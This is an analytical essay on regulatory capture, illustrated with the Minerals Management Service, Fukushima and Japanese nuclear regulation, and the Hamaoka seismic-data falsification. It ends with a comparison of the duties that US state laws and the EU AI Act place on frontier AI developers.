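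Few cases pass Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. They think the closest in the United States is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the board's decisions. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think that people currently see capture far too often. The standard also shares a problem with reasonable-effort duties, because in both the accuser needs evidence held by the industry.

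Capture is even harder to prove when the law requires only what is reasonable. Carpenter suggests on ProMarket that one can infer the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works if a statute sets a dose limit and the regulator ignores it. But suppose the extra metre of wall at the estuary plant cost £100 million and brought a benefit of £20 million. A regulator could require the extra metre by using a multiplier of ten or decide against requiring it by using a multiplier of two, and HSE's rules of thumb might support either. If the regulator chose two, an outsider would have to find out why in order to prove capture.

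Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where it is not. If a rule costs £40 million a year and prevents £100 million of harm, the public gains £60 million. If firms weaken the rule until it prevents only £60 million of harm at the same cost, the public still gains £20 million. Abolition makes sense only if the harm prevented falls below £40 million, and even then a new agency might do better.

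Stigler worried about firms that obtain regulation to keep out competitors. In high-hazard licensing, the greater danger is what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken rules or enforcement below what the law or the public interest requires. Moss and Carpenter observe that single-industry regulators have become far less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. The NRC is an exception, and it deals with the same few companies for decades.

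### Rewards

A firm can reward an official directly, through a gift or the prospect of a better-paid job, or reward the whole agency by supporting its budget. It can also support politicians, who then press the agency on the firm's behalf. The threat of a lawsuit or a complaint to Congress may also deter an official who wants to be strict.

Funding a regulator through fees is especially dangerous where firms can choose their regulator. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, one of several American banking regulators, seemed to attract fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation. Reactor owners also pay fees to the NRC, but they cannot switch to another agency.

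In a 1991 article, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled how a firm can capture an agency by rewarding it. In their model, the firm knows its own costs, and the agency sometimes finds evidence of them. The agency can hide that evidence but cannot forge it, and the legislature learns only what the agency reports. The firm will therefore pay the agency to hide evidence that would hurt the firm.

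Suppose the firm at the estuary plant avoids building the extra metre by claiming that it would cost £250 million, and an official then finds a contractor's quotation showing that the true cost is £30 million. If she reports it, the firm must build. If she hides it, the firm saves £30 million, so it would pay up to that amount for her silence. A cash bribe would be risky, so the firm might offer her a generous job later. If each pound the firm spends this way is worth 50p to her, the offer is worth up to £15 million to her.

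The legislature could outbid the firm by rewarding officials for the evidence they report, but that may be expensive. It could also make the duty depend less on what the agency reports. If every plant had to build the extra metre whatever it cost, the quotation would not matter and nobody would pay to hide it. But a plant on difficult ground, where the metre costs £300 million, would have to build it too. Laffont and Tirole argue that some loss of this kind can be worth accepting, because it reduces what the firm can gain by buying the agency's silence.

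This is a reason to prefer fixed rules regardless of how easily an inspector can apply them. But it applies only where officials might stay silent in return for personal gain. Carpenter and Moss also complain that Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation does not test the theory empirically.

### Information

An agency can favour a firm without receiving any reward if it depends on the firm's data and lacks the staff to question them. The firm decides what to measure, which assumptions to use and what to put in the summary. Officials then make a decision that is reasonable given their evidence, but the omissions in that evidence all favour the firm. The FAA made such decisions based on Boeing's descriptions of MCAS.

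Besides withholding facts, interest groups can overwhelm an agency with complex material, because administrative law requires it to consider every submission. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on this point. An environmental group with two engineers cannot answer thousands of pages of modelling, so the agency may hear detailed criticism from only one side.

Dependence on a firm's information is not itself capture. The false statements to the NRC about Davis-Besse were deliberate, but one deception at one plant does not establish the consistent or repeated steering of regulation that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

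### Culture

Officials may also adopt an industry's outlook because they have similar training to people in the industry and spend time with them. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they know socially or see as members of their own group or as having higher status. He describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff from a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that they worked for the bank's regular regulator.

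Experiments support the general mechanism. In one that Kwak describes, Swiss military officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, researchers gave some participants "star" status, supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact almost at random. The other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

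These studies show that group membership and status can affect behaviour even when they carry no relevant information, but not how far the effect would lead a trained inspector to accept a poor safety case. An inspector's trust in a fellow engineer may be justified, because someone who has worked on a reactor often knows more about it. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that culture determined a regulator's decision.

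### What the revolving door can tell us

When staff move between a regulator and its industry, capture could occur through all three routes. These moves offer officials a reward, give firms people who know how the agency works, and make the two sides more alike. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

The count of 148 shows that the traffic was substantial, but not what those people did while they were regulators. An official who hopes for a job might go easy on a future employer. She might also be strict, because a firm has more reason to hire someone who is known for finding faults and understands demanding rules.

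To test whether officials who later joined the industry had been lenient, a researcher would have to compare their decisions before they left with those of colleagues who stayed, on similar cases. If those who left had issued 8 citations per 100 inspections and those who stayed had issued 12, the first group might have been lenient, or they might have inspected better plants. Randomly assigning inspectors to plants would remove much of that doubt.

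### Explanations that resemble capture

Lenient regulation can have other causes, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Why the regulator is lenient | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The industry has steered it away from the public interest | Decisions that change after favours, threats or misleading submissions |
| Underfunding | It cannot check what firms tell it | Mistakes in both directions, including delays and errors that cost firms money |
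| Political direction | Elected politicians want more production | Laws, budgets or instructions that put output first |
| Honest agreement | Its officials think the firm is right | Reasons that still convince independent experts who have no ties to the industry |

When a regulator sides with industry, honest agreement is the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. While the case was under way, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant the fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where the bank had based its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

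The timing looks suspicious, but Kwak notes that one could argue for the rule in good faith, since credit may become cheaper if banks do not have to comply with fifty sets of fee restrictions. He thinks disputes like this, with a plausible public interest on each side, are normal in regulation. In his blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part of his chapter had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

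The boundary between capture and political direction is also unclear, because firms lobby politicians too. Carpenter and Moss allow that an industry can capture a legislature, but they think deregulation that voters have endorsed at repeated elections is less likely to be capture than a retreat by officials acting on their own.

### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster?* that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated the Deepwater Horizon rig, looked at first glance like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. The MMS was part of the US Department of the Interior and had about 1,600 staff. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated offshore drilling. About a month after the explosion of April 2010, the Secretary of the Interior announced that he would break up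 the agency.

The department's inspector general had already found serious misconduct. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) summarises two sets of findings. The first, from September 2008, mainly concerned a unit that took the government's royalties as oil and gas instead of money. Nine employees had accepted industry gifts, including meals, trips and golf tournaments, and two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. In a separate case, senior officials had arranged consulting contracts that two of them received after retiring.

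The second report, from May 2010, concerned safety regulation. Staff at the office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five that oversaw drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, had accepted lunches, tickets to sports events, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies. One employee said that nearly all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and that some had known the companies' staff all their lives. The gifts stopped in 2007, after the MMS's regional director alleged that hunting and fishing trips from a drilling company had led one of his supervisors to write a letter supporting the company's $90 million insurance claim for a sunken rig.

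Two of the routes to capture were present at Lake Charles, where companies gave inspectors rewards and the two sides shared a background. But The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's argument that the worst behaviour occurred in the revenue unit, which did not regulate safety. The letter about the rig comes closest to a favour exchanged for an official act, but it concerned insurance. The gifts at Lake Charles had ended almost three years before the blowout. They prove that companies sought influence over inspectors, but not that this influence weakened the regulation of BP's well.

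The presidential commission on the disaster called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). It also found many shortcomings at the MMS. Carrigan quotes one of the commission's co-chairmen, who described the agency as "certainly outgunned and possibly captured".

There is good evidence that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) lacked the resources to match the industry it regulated. Between 1983 and 1997 the budget for its regulatory programme fell by 24%. The wider offshore division, which also handled leasing, shrank from almost 1,100 staff to 853. The regulatory budget then grew by 28% up to 2009, but only to about 97% of its 1983 level, while companies were moving into deeper water. *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010)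 reports that after the Macondo blowout the government had to bring in more outside experts once it became clear how limited the MMS's scientific knowledge was.

The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found that the agency had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the marine mammals of the Gulf of Mexico. The mistake suggests that nobody read the plan carefully, since an official who wanted to favour BP would have had no reason to leave it in. The agency's response to a consultant's warning is harder to excuse. Six years before the blowout, the consultant warned that the device meant to stop one might not work in deep water, but the MMS required no changes. The agency knew of at least this one important risk, so ignorance cannot explain all of its failures.

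### Whether the agency's conflicting duties were to blame

Many commentators blamed the 1982 decision to have one agency both collect oil revenue and regulate drilling. Strict regulation would reduce production, and therefore the revenue the agency collected. Carrigan's wider research gives this view some support. Using the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes, he found that regulators with other duties scored over 15% lower, even after he allowed for how clearly their staff understood the agency's goals.

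The evidence from the MMS itself suggests that it did not sacrifice safety to collect more revenue. If it had, it should have been good at collecting revenue, yet most of the criticism it received from Congress concerned that work. The agency ran revenue collection mainly from Colorado and drilling regulation mainly from near the Gulf, and the offshore staff failed to pass on production data that the revenue staff needed for their audits. Carrigan also found that the two divisions' budgets tended to move in opposite directions, which suggests that they competed for funds.

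The absence of congressional complaints about safety is weaker evidence than he implies, because a Congress that wanted more drilling had little reason to object to lenient regulation. The budget pattern rests on only 27 years of figures, and two budgets can move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons.

Critics also objected that Congress let the MMS keep part of the rent from oil leases. But the agency kept rent only from leases that were not yet producing oil, so a regulator that wanted to protect this income would have delayed drilling permits, not rushed them. Congress also decided how much the agency could keep.

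The more important conflict was that the same division of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed for development and regulated the drilling. Carrigan argues that this let the agency put production ahead of safety when politicians and the public wanted more oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, likewise concludes that the MMS approved BP's drilling quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. Funding for the offshore division rose briefly in 1991 and 1992, after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill had alarmed the public, and then fell again. This pattern fits Weingast's model, in which an agency follows the issues that win votes, better than it fits the idea that agencies decline steadily as they age.

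Political pressure and a lack of expertise explain the conduct of the Minerals Management Service better than gifts to its inspectors do. The agency was responsible for both leasing and safety, and the conflict between them made the pressure more effective. Oil companies may have helped to create that pressure by lobbying, in which case part of the capture took place in Congress. But members of Congress from the Gulf states also represented many voters whose jobs depended on oil, and the evidence does not separate the influence of lobbying from that of voters.

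The government's reforms only partly matched this diagnosis. In October 2010 it moved revenue collection to a separate office, although there was little sign that revenue had corrupted regulation, and the move risked making it even harder to share production data. A year later it put leasing and safety into separate bureaus, which addressed the more serious conflict. Japan also overhauled its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011, partly because critics thought it too had conflicting duties. Separation can stop a leasing manager from setting a safety inspector's priorities, but the inspector still needs enough expertise to challenge an oil company and enough political support to refuse it a permit.

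## Nuclear regulation in Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulators worked for the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set energy policy, and its minister licensed reactors. METI's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) supervised them day to day. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines for reviewing designs.

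METI officials often took jobs in industry after they retired, a practice known as *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). In January 2011, Toru Ishida became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a few months after he retired as head of METI's energy agency. He came from the side of METI that promoted nuclear power, so his move is better evidence of TEPCO's closeness to the ministry than of the industry jobs a NISA inspector could expect after retirement.

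In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission encouraged operators to prepare for severe accidents, in which a reactor's core is badly damaged, but did not require it, so an operator with a poor plan broke no rule. The rules on tsunamis were binding but vague. A METI ordinance required "appropriate measures" if a tsunami was likely to damage a reactor, and a 2006 guideline required designers to allow for very rare tsunamis, but neither specified a height or a probability.

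### The tsunami estimates

TEPCO built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above sea level. When it obtained its licence, it assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.122 metres. The emergency generators stood on the ground floor or in the basement, so a flood at the 10-metre level could disable them all at once. The Supreme Court of Japan gives these details in *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), in a compensation case over the accident.

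In 2002 two groups of experts gave conflicting guidance. A subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose members included utility employees, published a method for calculating the tsunami a plant should withstand. The method was based on past tsunamis and included no source in the ocean trench off Fukushima. TEPCO used it to raise its tsunami estimate to 5.7 metres. In July the government's Earthquake Research Committee warned that an earthquake like the one that caused the great tsunami of 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench, and put the chance at about 20% in 30 years.

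A 20% chance in 30 years is about 0.74% a year. If a quarter of those earthquakes struck close enough to flood the plant, it would flood about once in 540 years. The international goal for existing reactors was no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. To meet it, the plant would have had to survive about 95% of such floods without severe damage.

NISA asked TEPCO about the warning in August 2002. TEPCO replied that no such earthquake had occurred off Fukushima in recorded history. NISA told it to find out why the committee disagreed. TEPCO consulted one of the experts involved, who had objected to the committee's conclusion, and then told NISA it would study the question using probabilities. NISA accepted this. In September 2006 NISA told operators to reassess their plants against the new guideline, but four and a half years later TEPCO had not submitted its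 final report on Fukushima Daiichi.

Around April 2008, a TEPCO affiliate calculated that the earthquake the committee had described could send water up to 15.707 metres above sea level at the south-east of the site and flood the ground beside one reactor building to a depth of about 2.6 metres. TEPCO's engineers showed the estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. In July he decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the committee's warning before TEPCO built any defences. TEPCO did not give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011.

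Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. The resulting tsunami flooded the ground around the main buildings up to 5.5 metres deep and disabled the emergency generators. The three reactors in operation at the time overheated, and their fuel melted.

The minister overseeing NISA could have acted earlier under Article 40 of the Electricity Business Act, which allowed him to order a plant that broke the technical standards to make alterations or stop operating. Anyone who disobeyed faced up to three years in prison. The minister never issued such an order over the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi. The government later argued that Article 40 did not cover a plant's basic design. On that view, the minister could only revoke the licence or offer guidance.

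### Collusion or uncertainty

Japan's parliament set up its own investigation commission, whose ten members included a seismologist, a chemist and two lawyers. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, and its 2012 report blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture".

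The investigating commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification for this position. TEPCO resisted new rules through the utilities' trade association. The investigating commission thought TEPCO feared that the rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

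The regulated companies supplied the regulator's reasons for a weaker rule on power failures, which is strong evidence of capture. TEPCO's lobbying suggests that it intended to weaken regulation, as Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. The evidence on the tsunami estimate is less clear, because NISA had not seen the figure and so could not have been protecting TEPCO from it.

Scientific uncertainty explains some of the delay, and it might have made even a fully independent regulator hesitate to order an expensive seawall. In March 2003 the Earthquake Research Committee rated the reliability of its own warning "slightly low" for both the location and the probability of an earthquake. In January 2006 experts advising the government's disaster council excluded large earthquakes off Fukushima from their planning because nobody had confirmed that such earthquakes recurred there.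 Some researchers thought that earthquakes of the 1896 type required particular seabed features.

Scientific uncertainty gave TEPCO a respectable reason to wait, and NISA let it keep the plant running in the meantime. But that uncertainty did not justify waiting for years without an independent calculation, and the real tsunami could have been higher than the estimate, as it was. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors much sooner than it could have built a seawall. The argument about weak powers is also unconvincing, because METI could have tested its reading of Article 40 by issuing an order, or asked parliament for a clearer power.

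### What the courts decided

Residents sued the state for failing to use Article 40, and the Sendai High Court ruled for them in 2020. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan reversed the ruling by three votes to one. Under Japanese law, a failure to regulate is unlawful only if it is "extremely unreasonable". The residents also had to show that regulation would have prevented the accident, and the majority decided the case on this point. The majority thought that if the minister had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed to stop the tsunami it had estimated. Such a wall would mainly have protected the south-east side, but the real tsunami also came over the east side.

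CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* criticises the court for avoiding a clear ruling on whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority also relied heavily on industry practice. It assumed that TEPCO would have built only a wall, because few people in Japan then thought a wall was inadequate. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, compared the case to a medical accident, saying that a hospital is not negligent for lacking equipment that other hospitals do not have and no standard requires.

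Justice Miura, dissenting, rejected that kind of defence, as Judge Hand had in *The T. J. Hooper*. Miura wrote that the regulator's and TEPCO's own neglect should not determine which precautions were necessary. Some plants in Japan and abroad already had a degree of watertight protection, and he thought TEPCO could have installed it in time if the minister had acted by about July 2003.

Miura's view of industry practice is more persuasive than the majority's. A regulator that never asks for stronger precautions helps to keep industry practice weak, and should not be able to cite that practice in its defence. He had more difficulty showing that doors designed for about 2.6 metres of water would have withstood 5.5 metres. He argued that engineers would have added a safety margin, and that even the unprotected buildings had kept out some of the water.

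Justice Kusano, also in the majority, concluded that the plant would probably have avoided a similar accident in the smaller earthquake that the committee had predicted, because weaker shaking would have left its outside power supply working. But his conclusion depended partly on luck, and he wrote that this filled him "with horror". For example, one reactor happened to have no fuel in its core that day, and another was temporarily receiving power through its neighbour.

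Courts also considered whether TEPCO's executives were personally liable. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen, or $94 billion (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). It found that they had put off decisions about the tsunami risk instead of taking precautions (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*).

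In February 2016, court-appointed lawyers charged three former Tepco executives with negligence. The case concerned the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly evacuees, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. One later died, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the other two. Newsday reports that the judges considered a tsunami as large as the one in 2011 unforeseeable. The Japan Times (2025) notes that the case ended with nobody held criminally responsible.

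Muto had seen an estimate of 15.7 metres, but experts disagreed about the earthquake behind it. Under a negligence standard, an executive can cite such disagreement as a reason for waiting. The acquittals show that the prosecution could not prove criminal negligence, but they do not establish that TEPCO had been careful enough.

Compensation for victims does not depend on these rulings, because Japanese law makes the operator pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. Kanno wrote that the state had already given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance to help it pay. The law required TEPCO to hold insurance or other cover of only 120 billion yen for each site, about an eightieth of that sum. A company that expects the state to meet most of the cost of an accident has less reason to pay for precautions.

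### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The government attached it to the environment ministry instead of METI and gave it five commissioners who were meant to decide independently. Parliament also changed the law to make severe-accident measures compulsory and to let the regulator order an existing plant to meet the current criteria for a new licence. This removed the doubt about whether the regulator could require changes to an old plant's basic design.

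The NRA has used its new powers. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for new anti-terrorism facilities. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart application for the first time since the reform, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

The new system also shifted the burden of delay from the public to the companies. NISA had let Fukushima Daiichi run while TEPCO studied the tsunami risk, but reactors that shut after the accident now have to pass the NRA's review before they restart. In January 2026, only 13 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors were operating, another 20 were offline, and owners were decommissioning the remaining 24, according to the Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). Keeping reactors shut protects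 the public better during a dispute, but it also gives companies a strong reason to get through the review quickly.

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric owns the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there. The review required it to calculate the strongest shaking the plant should withstand. The NRA broadly approved the result in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

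Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that staff had chosen the wave first and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion.

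Suppose a company runs 200 simulations, and the peak shaking averages 1,000 units. Its staff prefer a wave that peaks at 800, so they submit it with 19 others whose peaks average 800. If the regulator checks only those 20, it will find that the chosen wave is the closest to their average. It can discover the trick only by asking for the other 180 or running its own simulations.

The NRA began investigating in February 2025 after a whistleblower contacted it, and Chubu admitted the falsification in December. In January 2026 the NRA halted the review, although the government wanted reactors to restart sooner. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct "outrageous". In September Chubu said it would withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. The outside committee found that workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate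 the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

The NRA's response is good evidence that it can resist both a utility and the government's wish for more nuclear power. Its review is harder to defend, because after more than nine years the agency approved the shaking estimate without discovering how Chubu had chosen the data. Its independence from METI did not give it a way to check what Chubu left out. TEPCO had also withheld its tsunami estimate from NISA, but Fukushima Daiichi was running at the time, whereas the Hamaoka reactors stayed shut throughout the review.

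Chubu submitted an improvement plan on 26 November 2026 (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). It will have to apply again if it wants to restart the reactors.

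## What AI laws require of developers

US law does not require companies to get a licence to train or release frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Chubu Electric, by contrast, had to keep its Hamaoka reactors shut until Japan's regulator approved them. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary safeguards, and congressional proposals for binding ones have yet to become law. Several states, however, have placed duties on developers.

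The closest requirement to a licence is a disclosure filing. From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Act in 2026, requires the statement to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The state office that receives the statement makes no finding about safety, and the Act does not let it turn a company away because its model is dangerous. Illinois will require a similar filing from the same date. In both states, a company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

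Legislators have proposed or adopted the main duties in five texts: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315; and the European Union's AI Act. The texts rely on some of the five kinds of duty much more than others.

| Duty | Where AI law uses it |
|---|---|
| Achieve a fixed result | Deadlines for reporting incidents, but no limit on how dangerous a model may be |
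| Reduce risk as far as reasonable | The EU AI Act comes closest, but has no test for how far is enough |
| Make a reasonable effort | SB 1047 after its August 2024 amendments, and ordinary negligence law |
| Follow one's own plan | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Publish a truthful statement | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |

The state laws use precise numbers to define which developers have duties, but not to specify how safe a model must be. A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it, and a developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

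### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

SB 1047 would have put a general safety duty on developers. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the amended bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

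Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of such harm. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the new wording emphasized testing and reducing risk because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the most common standard in tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. The amended bill listed factors for judging a developer's care, including the quality of its safety protocol and risk investigation.

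"Reasonable care" and "reasonable assurance" can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the best available tests detect that ability 70% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the tests miss 30. If the tests never flag a safe model, 930 models pass, and about 3% of those are dangerous. A developer who ran the best tests has probably taken reasonable care over testing, but anyone who needs reasonable assurance could still refuse to accept a 3% chance that the model is dangerous.

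Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concludes that the bill's original standard of reasonable assurance probably demanded more care and more confidence than the reasonable care standard that replaced it. It adds that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent behind it, so the likely result of the change was less rigour but more legal certainty. Some opponents had claimed that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, although the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thinks this misreading helped to get the phrase removed.

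The argument from precedent is weaker than it looks. A court can use cases about tugs and factories to decide which questions to ask, such as what the developer could foresee and what a further precaution would have cost. But those cases don't establish how much testing a frontier model needs, so the first developer to face that question would have learned the answer at trial.

But "reasonable assurance" would have been no clearer, because SB 1047 left the judgement to developers and had no detailed technical rules like those that give the phrase much of its content in nuclear licensing. The August amendments also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' safety protocols, and left an existing agency to issue voluntary safety guidance.

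The change of wording also weakened the bill less than it seems, because the amended version separately banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that had tested with great care would still have broken the law if a court found the remaining 3% chance of such harm unreasonable.

Another August amendment probably weakened the bill more. For most violations, it let courts impose fines only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Brookings calls this the most significant amendment and reports that the AI company Anthropic requested it. Before the change, according to Brookings, the Attorney General could have sued over negligent practices before any harm occurred. Courts could still have ordered a developer to change its behaviour, but Calvin notes that California law reserves such orders for conduct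 that threatens irreparable injury. A careless developer could easily have gone years without a disaster, and during that time the state could not have fined it without showing imminent danger.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court ever had to interpret either phrase.

### Following one's own plan

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Its main clause requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs).

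The company decides what to commit to on each subject in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, explains that developers need only disclose "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bill mentions care only in the legislature's opening findings, which declare that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" but impose no duty that a developer could breach.

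New York made a similar retreat on a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York's law close to California's. It replaced the whole article, and the new article contains no ban on releases.

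New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it only to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. This gives New York's Attorney General a better argument against a vague framework, though a company could describe a weak precaution in detail.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act uses California's wording for the framework duty, which begins on 1 January 2028, and adds an annual independent audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on this approach to frontier models.

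A company's duty to follow its own plan is easier to enforce when the plan is precise, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A company that tests for three weeks has clearly breached a framework that requires four weeks of testing before every release, but it may have complied with one that requires only "appropriate" testing. A company that publishes a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor that commits to little.

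A company can also change its promises, but all three states require it to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. It could drop the four-week commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old version remained binding until the company published the new one, but none of the Acts settles the point.

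Each Act also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one is not protected. Suppose an engineer falsely reports that the company has completed every test in its framework, and managers announce this. The exception may excuse the announcement if the managers had good reason to trust the engineer. It does not excuse the missing tests, because it covers only statements, and each Act also penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

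This duty is stricter than reasonable care in one respect, since a company can breach its framework without being negligent. It is much weaker in another, because a company can comply by keeping every promise in a poor framework.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison explains the bill's method but also exposes a weakness. Investors who dislike what a company discloses can decline to invest, but people who might die in an attack that a model made possible may not be its developer's customers, so they cannot respond by refusing to buy.

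### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and report serious incidents without undue delay.

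A developer can therefore breach European law by doing too little about a risk, even if it did everything it promised. But the Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce the risk. Article 55 has no equivalent of Britain's gross disproportion test that a European official could use to judge whether a developer should have spent another €10 million on safeguards.

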